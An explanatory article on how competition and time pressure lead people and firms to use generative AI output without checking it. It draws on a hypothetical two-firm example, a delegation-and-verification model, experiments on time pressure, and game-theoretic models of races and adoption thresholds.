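# How Competition Pushes People to Use AI Output They Have Not Checked

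## What does it mean for competition to force people to use unchecked AI output?

Generative AI systems, which write text, computer code and images on request, can produce in minutes work that used to take a person days. Checking whether the work is correct often takes much longer than producing it. When some people or firms use these systems to produce more, their competitors may have to keep up, and one way to do so is to pass on AI work without checking it. Economists, software researchers and scholars of science have each described parts of this process. It is harder to say how much of it comes from competition and how much from habit, ignorance or poor tools.

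In a hypothetical case, two small firms, Alder and Birch, write market reports for retailers. Each takes ten working days to produce a report, with six for research and drafting and four for checking the figures against their sources. Alder then starts drafting with an AI system, which cuts the first stage to one day. It still spends four days checking, so it delivers in five days without skipping any checks. The client is pleased and requires delivery within five working days in its next call for bids.

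Birch buys the same system. Its staff are new to it, so drafting takes them two days. Because they did not pick the sources themselves, they need five more days to trace them. That makes seven days of work, but Birch has only five. It lost the last contract to Alder and cannot risk losing another, so it delivers on day five, after three days of checking instead of five. One of the figures it did not check is a market size that the AI system made up.

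The client's analyst sees that the number does not match her own sales data and spends two days finding out why. She needed that time to write a paper for her board, so she has an AI system write it and sends it off after a quick read. The client has now seen two firms deliver a market report in five days and takes that to be the normal time, so a third bidder will have to match it.

The story has four links:

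1. Adoption raises output. People who take up AI produce more, or the same amount faster.
2. Higher output raises expectations. Clients, employers, editors or rivals come to treat the new amount or speed as normal.
3. Expectations crowd out checking. People who cannot meet the new standard with their checks intact meet it without them.
4. Unchecked output harms others or adds to their load, which renews the pressure.

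Each of these is a factual claim, and the chain stops if any of them is false. If the client had left its deadline at ten days, Alder would just have gained five free days. Birch would have had a good reason to keep its checks if the client had tested reports before paying for them.

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who sell design, software and marketing work online, 21 of whom used generative AI. One recalled an unwritten rule in his community that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars; now people do it for one to three. He first blamed underbidding by inexperienced freelancers, then template websites and AI. Another freelancer had a client who offered less and explained, "I can do this with AI, too." Hasan calls this an adoption bind, in which each worker adopts AI to stay employable while competitors' and clients'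 use of the same tools lowers what the work is worth. But only three of the 30 described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. The interviews are evidence about output and expectations, but they do not establish whether anyone checked their work less.

### The terms

Delegation means letting an AI system carry out a task for which a person or organisation remains responsible. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it and pass the result on unchecked.

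Checking, or verification, means finding out whether an output is correct before relying on it, for example by tracing a report's figures to their sources rather than just reading it for tone. Unchecked output is AI output that someone uses, signs or passes on without enough checking to know whether it is correct. How much checking is enough depends on the harm an error could cause, so a drug dose needs more than a lunch menu.

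Unchecked output can be correct. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) makes this point about science and calls checks that are still outstanding "verification debt". An idea that everyone treats as speculative creates no debt until a later claim or decision relies on it. Birch's draft was harmless on Birch's computer and became unchecked output when Birch sent it.

A hallucination is false content that an AI model presents as fact, like the invented market size. This differs from unchecked use, which refers to what a person did with the output. A better model may hallucinate less while its users check less, so the number of errors that get past them could rise or fall.

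The analyst lost two days to checking that the producer had skipped. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what they consider good and bad practice when colleagues send them AI-assisted work. Of the respondents, 63.6% said colleagues should at least read and verify the work before sending it, and 18.9% complained that they had to verify, cut or redo work because colleagues had skipped this review. The sample comes from one company. The question was also open-ended, so the percentages count only people who raised the matter unprompted, and the share who have had to clean up after someone may well be higher.

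### Producing and checking are separate costs

Let *p* be the days a firm needs to produce a report, *c* the days it needs to check it, and *D* the deadline in days. If *D* is at least *p* + *c*, the firm has time to check the whole report. If the deadline is shorter, only *D* − *p* days remain for checking. AI cut Alder's *p* from six to one and left *c* at four, so checking went from 40% of Alder's time to 80%, although the amount of checking stayed the same. If a client next asks for a report in three days, Alder would be a day short even if it could draft the report instantly.

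In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory on the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of checking the result. In their model, the cost of automating keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of checking depends on human time and on how long it takes to learn whether something worked. They note that people first took up AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which can be checked with a few seconds of looking. The gap between the two costs widens as AI systems take on longer tasks. They argue that under competition, deploying systems nobody has verified then becomes privately rational, since the firm keeps the gain and much of the risk falls on others.

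The length of an output is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that a brief answer can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while an expert may quickly assess a long summary of familiar material. A software worker in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) found that reviewing AI code with subtle errors took longer than writing the feature from scratch. Very accurate output can also be harder to check because, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes, inspectors tend to miss errors that have become rare.

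The volume of AI output also matters. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, but someone has to apply a better checker to each paper in turn. According to Celik and Al-Hashimi, mathematicians were still working through OpenAI's long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, when the company released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts. Higher volume can also increase harm even when the error rate falls. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, but makes one and a half times as many harmful approvals as before.

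### What looks similar

Birch's unchecked report could have come about in other ways, and the remedy would differ in each.

A company's staff might use unchecked AI output because they trust the machine too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The effect can be large even without competition. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot that was sometimes wrong on purpose. Those who consulted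 it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

People do not always overtrust AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. People can also use AI output unchecked without overtrusting it. Huang and colleagues show formally that an unbiased worker can choose to delegate and not check.

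Birch might also have copied Alder because Alder seemed to know something. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models this kind of imitation. In its simplest version, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint that is right more often than not, and each sees only what the earlier people did. If the first two adopt, the third adopts even when his own hint is unfavorable, because their choices suggest two favorable hints, which outweigh his one. Since he would have adopted either way, the fourth person learns nothing from his choice and adopts too, as does everyone after that. If hints are right 70% of the time, the paper's formula gives about a one-in-four chance that the crowd settles on the wrong choice.

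An information cascade of this kind differs from the adoption cascade in the story, where each adopter raises the pressure on the next. Information cascades rest on very little evidence, so a little public news can break them, whereas conformity that comes from payoffs or from penalties for standing out is rigid. Suppose someone publishes the AI system's true error rate. Birch would go back to checking if it had merely been copying Alder, but the news would change little if Birch had stopped checking to keep a client, since it already knew about the errors.

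Some people have time to check AI output and know the risk, but are careless and do not bother. For *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) surveyed 1,150 US employees about AI work that looks polished but leaves the effort to the recipient. Some 53% admitted to sending colleagues AI work that was unhelpful, low-effort or poor at least some of the time. Respondents mostly said they were stretched too thin, and the article attributes the problem to vague orders to use AI and overloaded teams. That may be right, but people who send bad work have an obvious reason to blame overload, and two of the three authors work for BetterUp, a coaching company. Overload is also not the same as competition, since a budget cut can cause it too.

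### How one could tell

Timing is probably the best clue to whether competition made a firm stop checking. Birch kept its checks while clients accepted a ten-day turnaround and cut them when a rival's speed became the standard. A careless firm would have cut them as soon as it got the software. So if competition is the cause, checking should fall after rivals speed up or deadlines tighten, and fall most where clients can easily switch. A firm with the same software but customers who cannot leave should keep checking.

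More time should also lead firms to check again, provided that every competitor gets it. If all bidders have seven days, Birch goes back to tracing its sources, but the extra days would change little at a firm that trusts the AI blindly. There is some evidence that time matters. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) reports that participants in hackathons, short contests to build software, said they normally reviewed AI code in small pieces but stopped doing so under time pressure. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of a tool for tracing AI answers to scientific papers, over half of the participants mentioned the short time, and one said it had made them depend on the AI more and check less. People who skip checks under pressure know what they are leaving out, which is another sign to look for.

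Shaw and Nave found that people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time when they had only 30 seconds per puzzle and 74.6% of the time when they had no limit, so time pressure doesn't explain most of the uncritical acceptance. Pay combined with immediate feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses cut the share of AI suggestions that people accepted without trying the problem themselves from 50.5% to 13.0%. These results show that unchecked use responds to incentives, as it must if competition is to cause it. But they don't establish that competition forces people to use unchecked output, because people who are merely careless also respond to bonuses, and a researcher's deadline is different from pressure from a rival.

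If competition is not the cause, people with no rivals and plenty of time should use unchecked output about as often as people under competitive pressure. Use should vary with how much a person trusts AI, and training or feedback should reduce it even if deadlines stay the same.

Cases where an employer requires people to use AI are harder to classify. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes an employer that required 200 queries to an AI tool. In the first month, 31.2% of employees used the tool for the first time, and when the target dropped to 100, usage clustered around that number instead. This looks a lot like quota-filling. Whether it counts as competition depends on why the employer set the quota, which we can't tell from the usage figures.

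Competition can also give people a reason to keep checking AI output. The small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria studied in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) verify AI output before using it because others may challenge it. In the experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers competing for contract extensions relied on AI less when an evaluator could see how much they used it. The effect of competition seems to depend largely on what the buyer can observe. Alder's client could see the delivery date at once, but could judge the quality of the figures only much later, if at all. When buyers can see errors as easily as late delivery, rivals have reason to compete on accuracy.

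### What "force" means

"Force" here means that people have alternatives but risk losing a job, a client or a publication if they choose them. Birch could have turned the job down, bid seven days and risked losing, or told the client plainly how little checking five days would allow. A firm with savings and ten clients is under less pressure than a freelancer with one.

Hasan interviewed a man who left graphic design for academic writing once the well-paid basic jobs had gone. He had an alternative, but it meant giving up his trade. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), students who would rather not use AI feel they must, because they see unemployment as the alternative. Large firms face the same kind of threat. According to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), the accounting group KPMG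 told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, that AI should make the audit cheaper, and threatened to find another auditor. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000.

These are cases of pressure to use AI or to charge less for work that AI may have sped up. Pressure to skip checks goes further, and nothing in the KPMG story suggests that Grant Thornton skipped any. Studies of "AI pressure" often don't cover pressure to skip checks, so they are weaker evidence for the third link than they first appear.

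A competitive threat can also put pressure on people when it isn't real. One of Hasan's freelancers received a lower offer because the client said AI could do the job, whether or not it could. Birch acted on a guess about what its client would do. The firms that insisted on seven days can show how much pressure there was. If they mostly kept their clients, Birch gave up its checks because of competition it had largely imagined.

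## Why would a careful person accept AI work without checking it?

Birch knowingly dropped two days of checks to keep a client. Such a choice makes sense only if the check is worth less to the person doing it than the time it takes. Huang and colleagues model this comparison mathematically. Their basic version has no deadlines or rivals, so it shows how much work could go unchecked simply because checking takes time.

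### The model

A worker has a task and an AI system that could do it. She chooses the probability *d* of handing the task over and the effort *s* she puts into checking the result, both between 0 and 1. If she finds an error, she discards the AI's answer and does the task by hand.

The task can come out right in three ways. She does it herself and gets it right, the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and she notices and redoes it correctly. The chance of a correct result, *P*, is the sum of the three:

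*P* = (1 − *d*) × *w* + *d* × *a* + *d* × (1 − *a*) × *φ* × *w*

Here *w* is the chance that the worker's own work is correct, *a* is the same chance for the AI, and *φ* (phi) is the chance that her check finds an error when there is one. More effort raises *φ*, but each extra bit of effort raises it by less. Her total cost, *K*, is:

*K* = (1 − *d*) × *C* + *d* × [*A* + *V* + (1 − *a*) × *φ* × *C*]

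*C* is the cost of doing the task by hand, *A* the cost of running the AI, and *V* the cost of checking, which rises with *s*. The last term is included because she has to redo the task whenever she finds an error. Checking therefore takes her time both to look for errors and to fix the ones she finds.

The worker gains *B* if the result is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, so her payoff is *B* × *P* − *L* × (1 − *P*) − *K*. Her employer (the paper's "institution") has a payoff of the same form, but with larger *B* and *L* and only part of *K*. Because the worker picks *d* and *s* to maximize her own payoff, having the AI can make her employer worse off. It can't make her worse off, since she could always ignore it.

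### A worked example

The paper's default values are illustrative, not measured. The AI is right 65% of the time and costs nothing to run, and the worker is right 75% of the time. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The employer gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure, and bears 30% of the worker's costs. A right result is therefore worth 14 more than a wrong one to the worker, and 26 more to the employer. A check at full effort costs the worker 1. Suppose doing the task by hand costs her 3.

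If she works by hand, her payoff is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 3 = 1.5, and the employer's is 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.9 = 6.6. If she passes on the AI's answer unchecked, her payoff is 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, and the employer's is 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9. Passing on the unchecked answer instead of working by hand therefore raises her payoff by 1.6 and lowers the employer's by 1.7.

Whether she does even better by checking depends on her checking skill. In the paper's example, the share of the AI's errors she finds is *φ* = 1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*), where *α* (alpha) is her skill and *s* is her effort. At full effort, a worker with a skill of 1 would find two thirds of the errors, and one with a skill of 0.3 would find three eighths. But the more skilled worker chooses an effort of about 0.65 and finds 56% of the errors, while the other chooses about 0.42 and finds 20%.

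| What the worker does | Chance of a correct result | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Uses AI, no check | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Uses AI, checks with skill 0.3 | 70% | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Uses AI, checks with skill 1 | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |

When the worker is skilled at checking, AI benefits both her and her employer. At a skill of 0.3, she still checks, but the employer is worse off than before she had the AI. Below a skill of about 0.19, her best choice is not to check at all. Suppose her skill is 0.1. Redoing a wrong answer is worth 14 × 0.75 − 3 = 7.5 to her, and the AI is wrong 35% of the time, so finding every error would bring her about 2.6. Her first bit of effort finds errors at a rate of only 0.2 per unit, so it is worth about 0.5 per unit, which is less than the 1 per unit it costs her.

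This worker knows that the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, but she passes its work on anyway because she would lose more by looking for the errors than she would gain.

A worker may lose little by checking AI work. If the worker with a skill of 0.3 checked at full effort, her employer's payoff would rise from 6.1 to 7.0, and hers would fall by only about 0.12. But she has no reason to accept even a small loss if nobody can see whether she checked. Huang and colleagues find that paying for observable checking makes more workers check.

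### When the worker's time becomes more valuable

Suppose an employer who used to expect eight reports a month now expects twelve. An hour spent checking one report now takes time away from another, so each hour is more valuable to the worker than before. Huang and colleagues do not model this change in the value of time, so the following calculation extends their model and is not a result from the paper. It multiplies the cost of working by hand and the cost of checking by the same factor, *r*. The AI, the worker's skill and the penalty she faces for an error stay the same.

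A worker with a skill of 0.3 finds 20% of the AI's errors at the original price. If her time costs 10% more, she finds 15%, and if it costs 20% more, 9%. The first bit of checking is worth her while only if

2 × 0.3 × 0.35 × (10.5 − 3*r*) > *r*

The left side is her gain from that first bit of effort, which is the rate at which it finds errors times the AI's error rate times the value of redoing a wrong answer. The right side is the cost of that effort. The two are equal when *r* is about 1.35, so she stops checking altogether once her time costs about 35% more. If only checking had become more expensive, she would have kept checking until the increase reached about 57%. She stops earlier because the errors she finds also cost more to fix.

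The employer's payoff has now fallen from 6.1 to 4.9. She won't go back to working by hand either, since that also takes time and would give her a payoff of about 0.4 instead of 3.1.

As workers' time becomes more valuable, the weakest checkers stop checking first. A worker with a skill of 0.2 stops after a rise of less than 4% in the value of her time, whereas a worker with a skill of 1 keeps checking until that value has well over doubled. A firm that raises its targets might therefore see no change in its best people's work and a sharp change in everyone else's.

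All this assumes that she loses no more from an error than before. If her rewards for accuracy and her penalties for mistakes also rose by 35%, she would check exactly as much as she did at the start. In this model, higher expectations lead her to stop checking only when the value of her time rises faster than what she stands to lose from a mistake. That is most likely when, as with Alder's client, people notice speed immediately but discover errors late or never.

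One variant of the paper's model represents a shortage of time as a fixed budget of time or attention that the worker's plan cannot exceed. With a budget of 0.6, some workers who would have done the task by hand no longer can, and those with little checking skill hand it to the AI and don't check. The limit doesn't affect the worker with a skill of 0.3, because she only wanted to spend 0.42 on checking. A budget below 0.42 would shorten her check but not end it, as long as she had any time left. If the model instead counts each unit of time more heavily against her, she may stop checking even when she has plenty of time.

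Birch had limited time left for checking and used all of it. The value of time matters more to a freelancer who could finish her checks this afternoon but would rather start the next paid job. If her rivals' speed made her time more valuable, competition has stopped her from checking without changing what she believes about the AI.

### Sudden switches and better AI

Checking fades out gradually in the example above, but the choice between working by hand and using AI is more abrupt. In the model, the worker's payoff changes at a constant rate as she delegates more, so she can always do at least as well by delegating all of the work or none of it as by delegating part of it.

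When workers can't check AI output at all, delegating lowers their accuracy by 10 percentage points, a loss worth 14 × 0.1 = 1.4, but saves them the cost of working by hand. They therefore delegate only when that manual cost exceeds 1.4. A worker whose manual cost is 1.39 does everything by hand and her employer gets 7.1, while a colleague whose manual cost is 1.41 delegates everything and the employer gets 4.9. A manager could hardly have told the two apart beforehand. Huang and colleagues suggest that this abrupt switch is why failures of accountability can appear suddenly instead of building up. They also find that the switch is smoother if delegation gets harder as workers hand over more of the task, because some then delegate only part of it, as is probably the case in most real jobs.

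A better AI can also lead a worker to switch from working by hand to delegating without a check. Take a fast worker whose manual cost is 1 and whose checking skill is 0.1. When the AI is right 65% of the time, she works by hand, which is worth 3.5 to her and 7.2 to her employer. When the AI improves to 70%, she delegates without a check because that is worth 3.8 to her, but the employer's payoff drops to 6.2 because the AI is still worse than she was. When Huang and colleagues apply the same five-percentage-point improvement to workers of every skill level, some become more valuable to the employer and others become less valuable.

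People who already delegate may also check less when the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to find. With a manual cost of 3, the minimum skill at which checking is worthwhile rises from 0.19 to 0.22 when the AI improves from 65% to 70%, so a worker with a skill of 0.2 stops checking. The employer still gains in this case, from about 5.0 to 6.2, because the worker was finding very few errors. Less checking is bad only if the errors that get through do more harm than before.

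Even a worker at the top of the skill scale, with a skill of 1, stops checking once the AI is right about 93% of the time. Her employer would still want her to check, because it has more at stake and bears less of the burden of checking. So the two can disagree about checking even when the AI is more accurate than the worker and both agree that she should use it.

The model covers one worker doing one task, and nobody else's choices affect hers, so it cannot show that one person's use of AI puts pressure on another. It also holds her checking skill fixed, though in practice people might lose that skill if they stop doing the work themselves. Its checker never mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one, but real people often do.

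Huang and colleagues fitted the model to data from one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician was correct in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone was correct in 36.8%. Huang and colleagues excluded the cases in which the AI was right and the clinician wrong, 4.9% of the total, because the model does not allow for them. They present this as a demonstration of how to estimate the model's quantities, not as a test of the model, and data from one clinician would be a weak test anyway.

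### Experiments with time pressure

If people accept AI work unchecked because checking takes too much time or effort, we would expect them to rely on AI more when checking is harder. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier research that found this. Experiments on time pressure come closer to the third link in the chain, though most of them measure how much people rely on AI rather than how much they check.

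For *Offloading Score* (2026), Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded each developer's screen and keystrokes and had a language model estimate how many steps the work would have taken without AI. By that estimate, AI saved 45.1% of the steps in the one-hour group and 30.8% in the four-hour group. The one-hour group used the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6% of its labelled interactions, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group, and rejected it less often (15.6% against 22.8%).

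This fits the third link quite well. The developers were experienced, worked on realistic tasks and chose their own tools. But someone can read code carefully, find nothing wrong and use it unchanged, so the figures for direct reuse don't show how much of the code went unchecked. The groups were also small, with 20 people each, and Padmakumar and colleagues designed the experiment to validate their measure, assuming that time pressure increases reliance.

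*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 28 pathology experts that did look at errors. The experts estimated what share of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumor cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in front of them. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), their average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

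The countdown did not make the experts abandon correct judgments more often. In each condition, wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct judgment in 19 of 280 cases, or about 7%. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value instead of 19.4. That difference might be real, but 19 cases per condition are too few to be confident. Overall, the AI helped under the countdown, reducing the experts' average error from 15.3 points to 12.2. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a clock on each one. A queue makes time more valuable, as the extended model assumes, but neither experiment included one.

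Relying on AI can be the right decision when time is short. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people documents of varying reliability and asked them to write an essay defending a decision. Each person had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot throughout, only in the first third, only in the last third, or not at all. People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse essays when they had 30.

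The extra 20 minutes helped people who began alone a lot, but helped those who began with the chatbot very little. This casts some doubt on the idea that people will return to careful work as soon as they have time. Once the chatbot had shaped their view of the problem, they may have seen little reason to use the time. However, Zhi and colleagues scored the essays and did not measure checking, so a participant might have checked every claim and still argued poorly.

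Other studies have found the opposite. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes earlier work in which people were more likely to drop their own first decision and accept an AI recommendation when they had more time. Rosbach and colleagues cite some studies in which time pressure reduced reliance on automation and others in which it increased reliance. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a time limit made little difference. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. If reading the AI's advice takes time, people in a hurry may ignore it, whereas a developer with an hour to build an application would struggle to finish without the AI's help.

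The model also implies that people should check harder when more depends on the answer. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but were no better at rejecting wrong AI advice, and if anything followed it more. They seem to have tried harder with little benefit, which the model could explain only if they were very bad at checking.

Skill seems to matter. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists far more than very experienced ones. The inexperienced group's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on AI. Both results fit a model in which poor checkers are the first to accept errors, but they fit automation bias just as well, because novices may trust the machine more.

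Interviews give a better idea of what people are thinking when they skip a check. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," one of them said, adding that the work just had to get done, even at lower quality. Another said that without AI, "we will be behind, because others are using AI tools". These two people resemble the worker in the model, who knows what she is giving up. But a third said that when really busy, they might not even notice that they had stopped paying attention. Being busy could therefore make that person less aware of what they are giving up, as well as making their time more valuable.

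In the second part of the study, 36 people did Python programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed a problem when the defect caused a visible failure, but when the code passed the automatic tests, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed it, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so the result does not show how haste affects checking. It suggests that people can be wrong about how well they check. A worker who overrates her checking will spend time on it, miss the error and pass it on with more confidence than if she had not checked at all.

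## When does adoption by some oblige the rest to follow?

The worker in Huang and colleagues' model has no rivals. When two firms compete, each can gain by no longer checking AI output, even if both would be better off if both checked.

### A contest between two firms

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, compete for work worth 10. Each has time either to write one report and check it, or to write two and check neither. The client gives all the work to the firm that offers more reports, and splits it equally if they offer the same number. A firm that skips its checks loses 3 on average because of errors, for example through refunds.

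| | Birch checks | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder checks | 5 each | Alder 0, Birch 7 |
| Alder skips | Alder 7, Birch 0 | 2 each |

If Birch checks, Alder gets 7 by skipping and 5 by checking. If Birch skips, Alder gets 2 by skipping and nothing by checking. Skipping is better by 2 either way, and Birch faces the same choice. So both skip and get 2 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had checked. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

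Skipping the checks is more profitable for Alder whatever Birch does, but Birch's choice determines what happens to Alder if it keeps checking. While Birch also checks, an owner who cares about accuracy can give up the extra 2 and still earn 5. Once Birch skips, Alder gets no work if it keeps checking.

Suppose the expected loss from errors is *L* instead of 3. Against a firm that checks, skipping brings 10 − *L* and checking brings 5. Against a firm that skips, skipping brings 5 − *L* and checking brings 0. In both cases, skipping is better when *L* is below 5, and checking is better when *L* is above 5.

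If a penalty is the only loss a firm risks by skipping the check, its expected loss is the penalty times the chance that the client catches it. At a 5% chance, a penalty of 60 gives the expected loss of 3. Checking becomes worthwhile only when the expected loss exceeds 5, which requires a penalty above 100, or ten times the value of the work. Some firms couldn't pay that. If a firm has only 40 to lose, the client would have to catch it more than 12.5% of the time. The same calculation applies to a court that fines lawyers for invented citations.

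The two firms may also have different amounts to lose. Say Birch is unknown and would lose 3, while Alder has a reputation to protect and would lose 6. Alder then checks its reports regardless of what Birch does, while Birch skips checking and gets all the work. Neither firm has lowered its standards because of the other, but the client now receives only unchecked reports. A fall in checking across a market is therefore weak evidence that competition made careful firms stop checking, since they may have lost the business instead.

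### Races for a fixed prize

The two firms lose out because the work is worth 10 however many reports they write. This is a rat race, a competition for a fixed number of prizes in which everyone's extra effort cancels out. Akerlof (1976) gave the idea a precise form in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*. In his example, an employer can't measure what each person on an assembly line contributes, so everyone gets an equal share of what the line produces. Abler workers can cope with a faster line, so someone who would prefer a moderate pace picks a faster one to avoid sharing pay with less able people. Almost everyone ends up working faster than they would like.

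Speed matters in this example because it is a sign of ability. A freelancer might likewise finish overnight a job the client doesn't need until Friday, because she worries that slow delivery would make her look less capable.

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models a rat race among research assistants who hope to enter top doctoral programs in economics. The number of places is fixed, and AI raises the productivity of all assistants and their professors. More assistants then earn strong recommendation letters, so each letter is worth less. If 200 assistants with strong letters compete for 100 places, each has a one-in-two chance. If 400 compete, the chance falls to one in four, even though each has produced more.

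Wang extends the argument to journals, which also have limited space. Once everyone can easily write a 50-page paper with 100 robustness checks (repeats of an analysis under different assumptions), editors and referees come to expect such papers. Competition for space in journals was growing long before generative AI. Wang cites Card and DellaVigna, who found that the top five economics journals accepted about 15% of submissions in the 1970s and 6% by the early 2010s, while the average paper nearly tripled in length.

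The mathematical result covers only the doctoral places. Wang gives only a verbal argument that publication standards will rise, and does not test the model's predictions, including the prediction that applicants will need more papers while no more of them get in. Wang also expects assistants' pay to fall or stay the same unless their work gets easier. This looks doubtful because assistants in the model accept low pay for a chance at a place, so professors should have to pay them more when that chance shrinks.

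The higher standard consists partly of checks, so if referees ask for robustness checks and can see whether the author ran them, AI could lead to more checking of that kind. It could also lead to many checks that an AI system ran and nobody has read. We can't tell from Wang's model which would happen, because it doesn't include whether people read what they submit.

### Firms that move only when others do

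In the contest, a firm does better by skipping checks whatever its rival does. Some firms instead prefer to keep checking while others do, and change their minds only when another firm stops.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives an example of two firms, one producing three times as much as the other. Both become twice as productive. Each can either halve its working hours and keep its output the same, or keep its hours and double its output. Customers spend a fixed total of 100, which is divided between the firms in proportion to their output. Longer hours mean higher running costs.

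In Dasdan's figures, if the small firm holds back by cutting its hours, the large firm earns 62.5 by doing the same and 60.7 by expanding, so it holds back. If the small firm expands, the large firm earns 47.5 by holding back and 50 by expanding, so it expands. The small firm does better by expanding in either case, so it expands and the large firm follows. The small firm then earns 12.5 and the large firm 50, whereas they would have earned 18.75 and 62.5 if both had held back.

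In this model, the large firm does follow the small one. The model is about working hours, but a firm could also use the time it saves to check AI output, and it would then face the same choice. The result depends on the assumption that total revenue and pay are fixed.

Dasdan lists five conditions for a trap of this kind and also applies them to races between AI developers:

1. Several actors decide independently.
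2. Each can hold back or seek an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if nobody did.
5. Something prevents them from enforcing an agreement to hold back.

In a single round, the private gain and the shared loss are enough to make a race the only stable outcome. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, treated them as necessary in every case, but the current version says they are necessary only when all the players are alike. When players differ, a firm can end up in the race without that private gain, as the large firm does even though it gains nothing by expanding first.

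Enforcement matters when the same firms meet repeatedly. Alder and Birch might both keep checking if each knew that the other would stop for good after catching it skipping. A firm that skipped would gain 2 once but, if caught, lose 3 in every later round. By Dasdan's formula, if each firm always catches the other, the arrangement holds as long as both value the next round at least 40% as much as the present one. If the chance of detection is 5%, they have to value it at least 93% as much.

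Two firms that bid against each other every month might manage that, but firms that meet once can't. The formula also assumes no false alarms, which is optimistic here because Birch can see that Alder has delivered two reports, but not whether Alder skipped its checks or found a quicker way to do them.

In a market with many firms, the spread of unchecked AI output depends partly on how many rivals each firm waits for before it stops checking. Suppose a firm that checks loses 1 unit of business for every 10% of its rivals that deliver faster by skipping checks. If it expects skipping checks to lose it 3 units through errors, it will keep checking until 30% of its rivals have stopped. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, calls this proportion a person's threshold.

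Mark Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he meant his threshold model to cover other choices between two options, including whether to adopt an innovation. A person's threshold is the number of others who must adopt before that person does. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 adopts first. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 adopt. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still adopt, but no one else would, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others.

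The average threshold has hardly changed, yet the number of adopters has fallen from 100 to one. If a person with a threshold of 1 joins the second group, everybody adopts.

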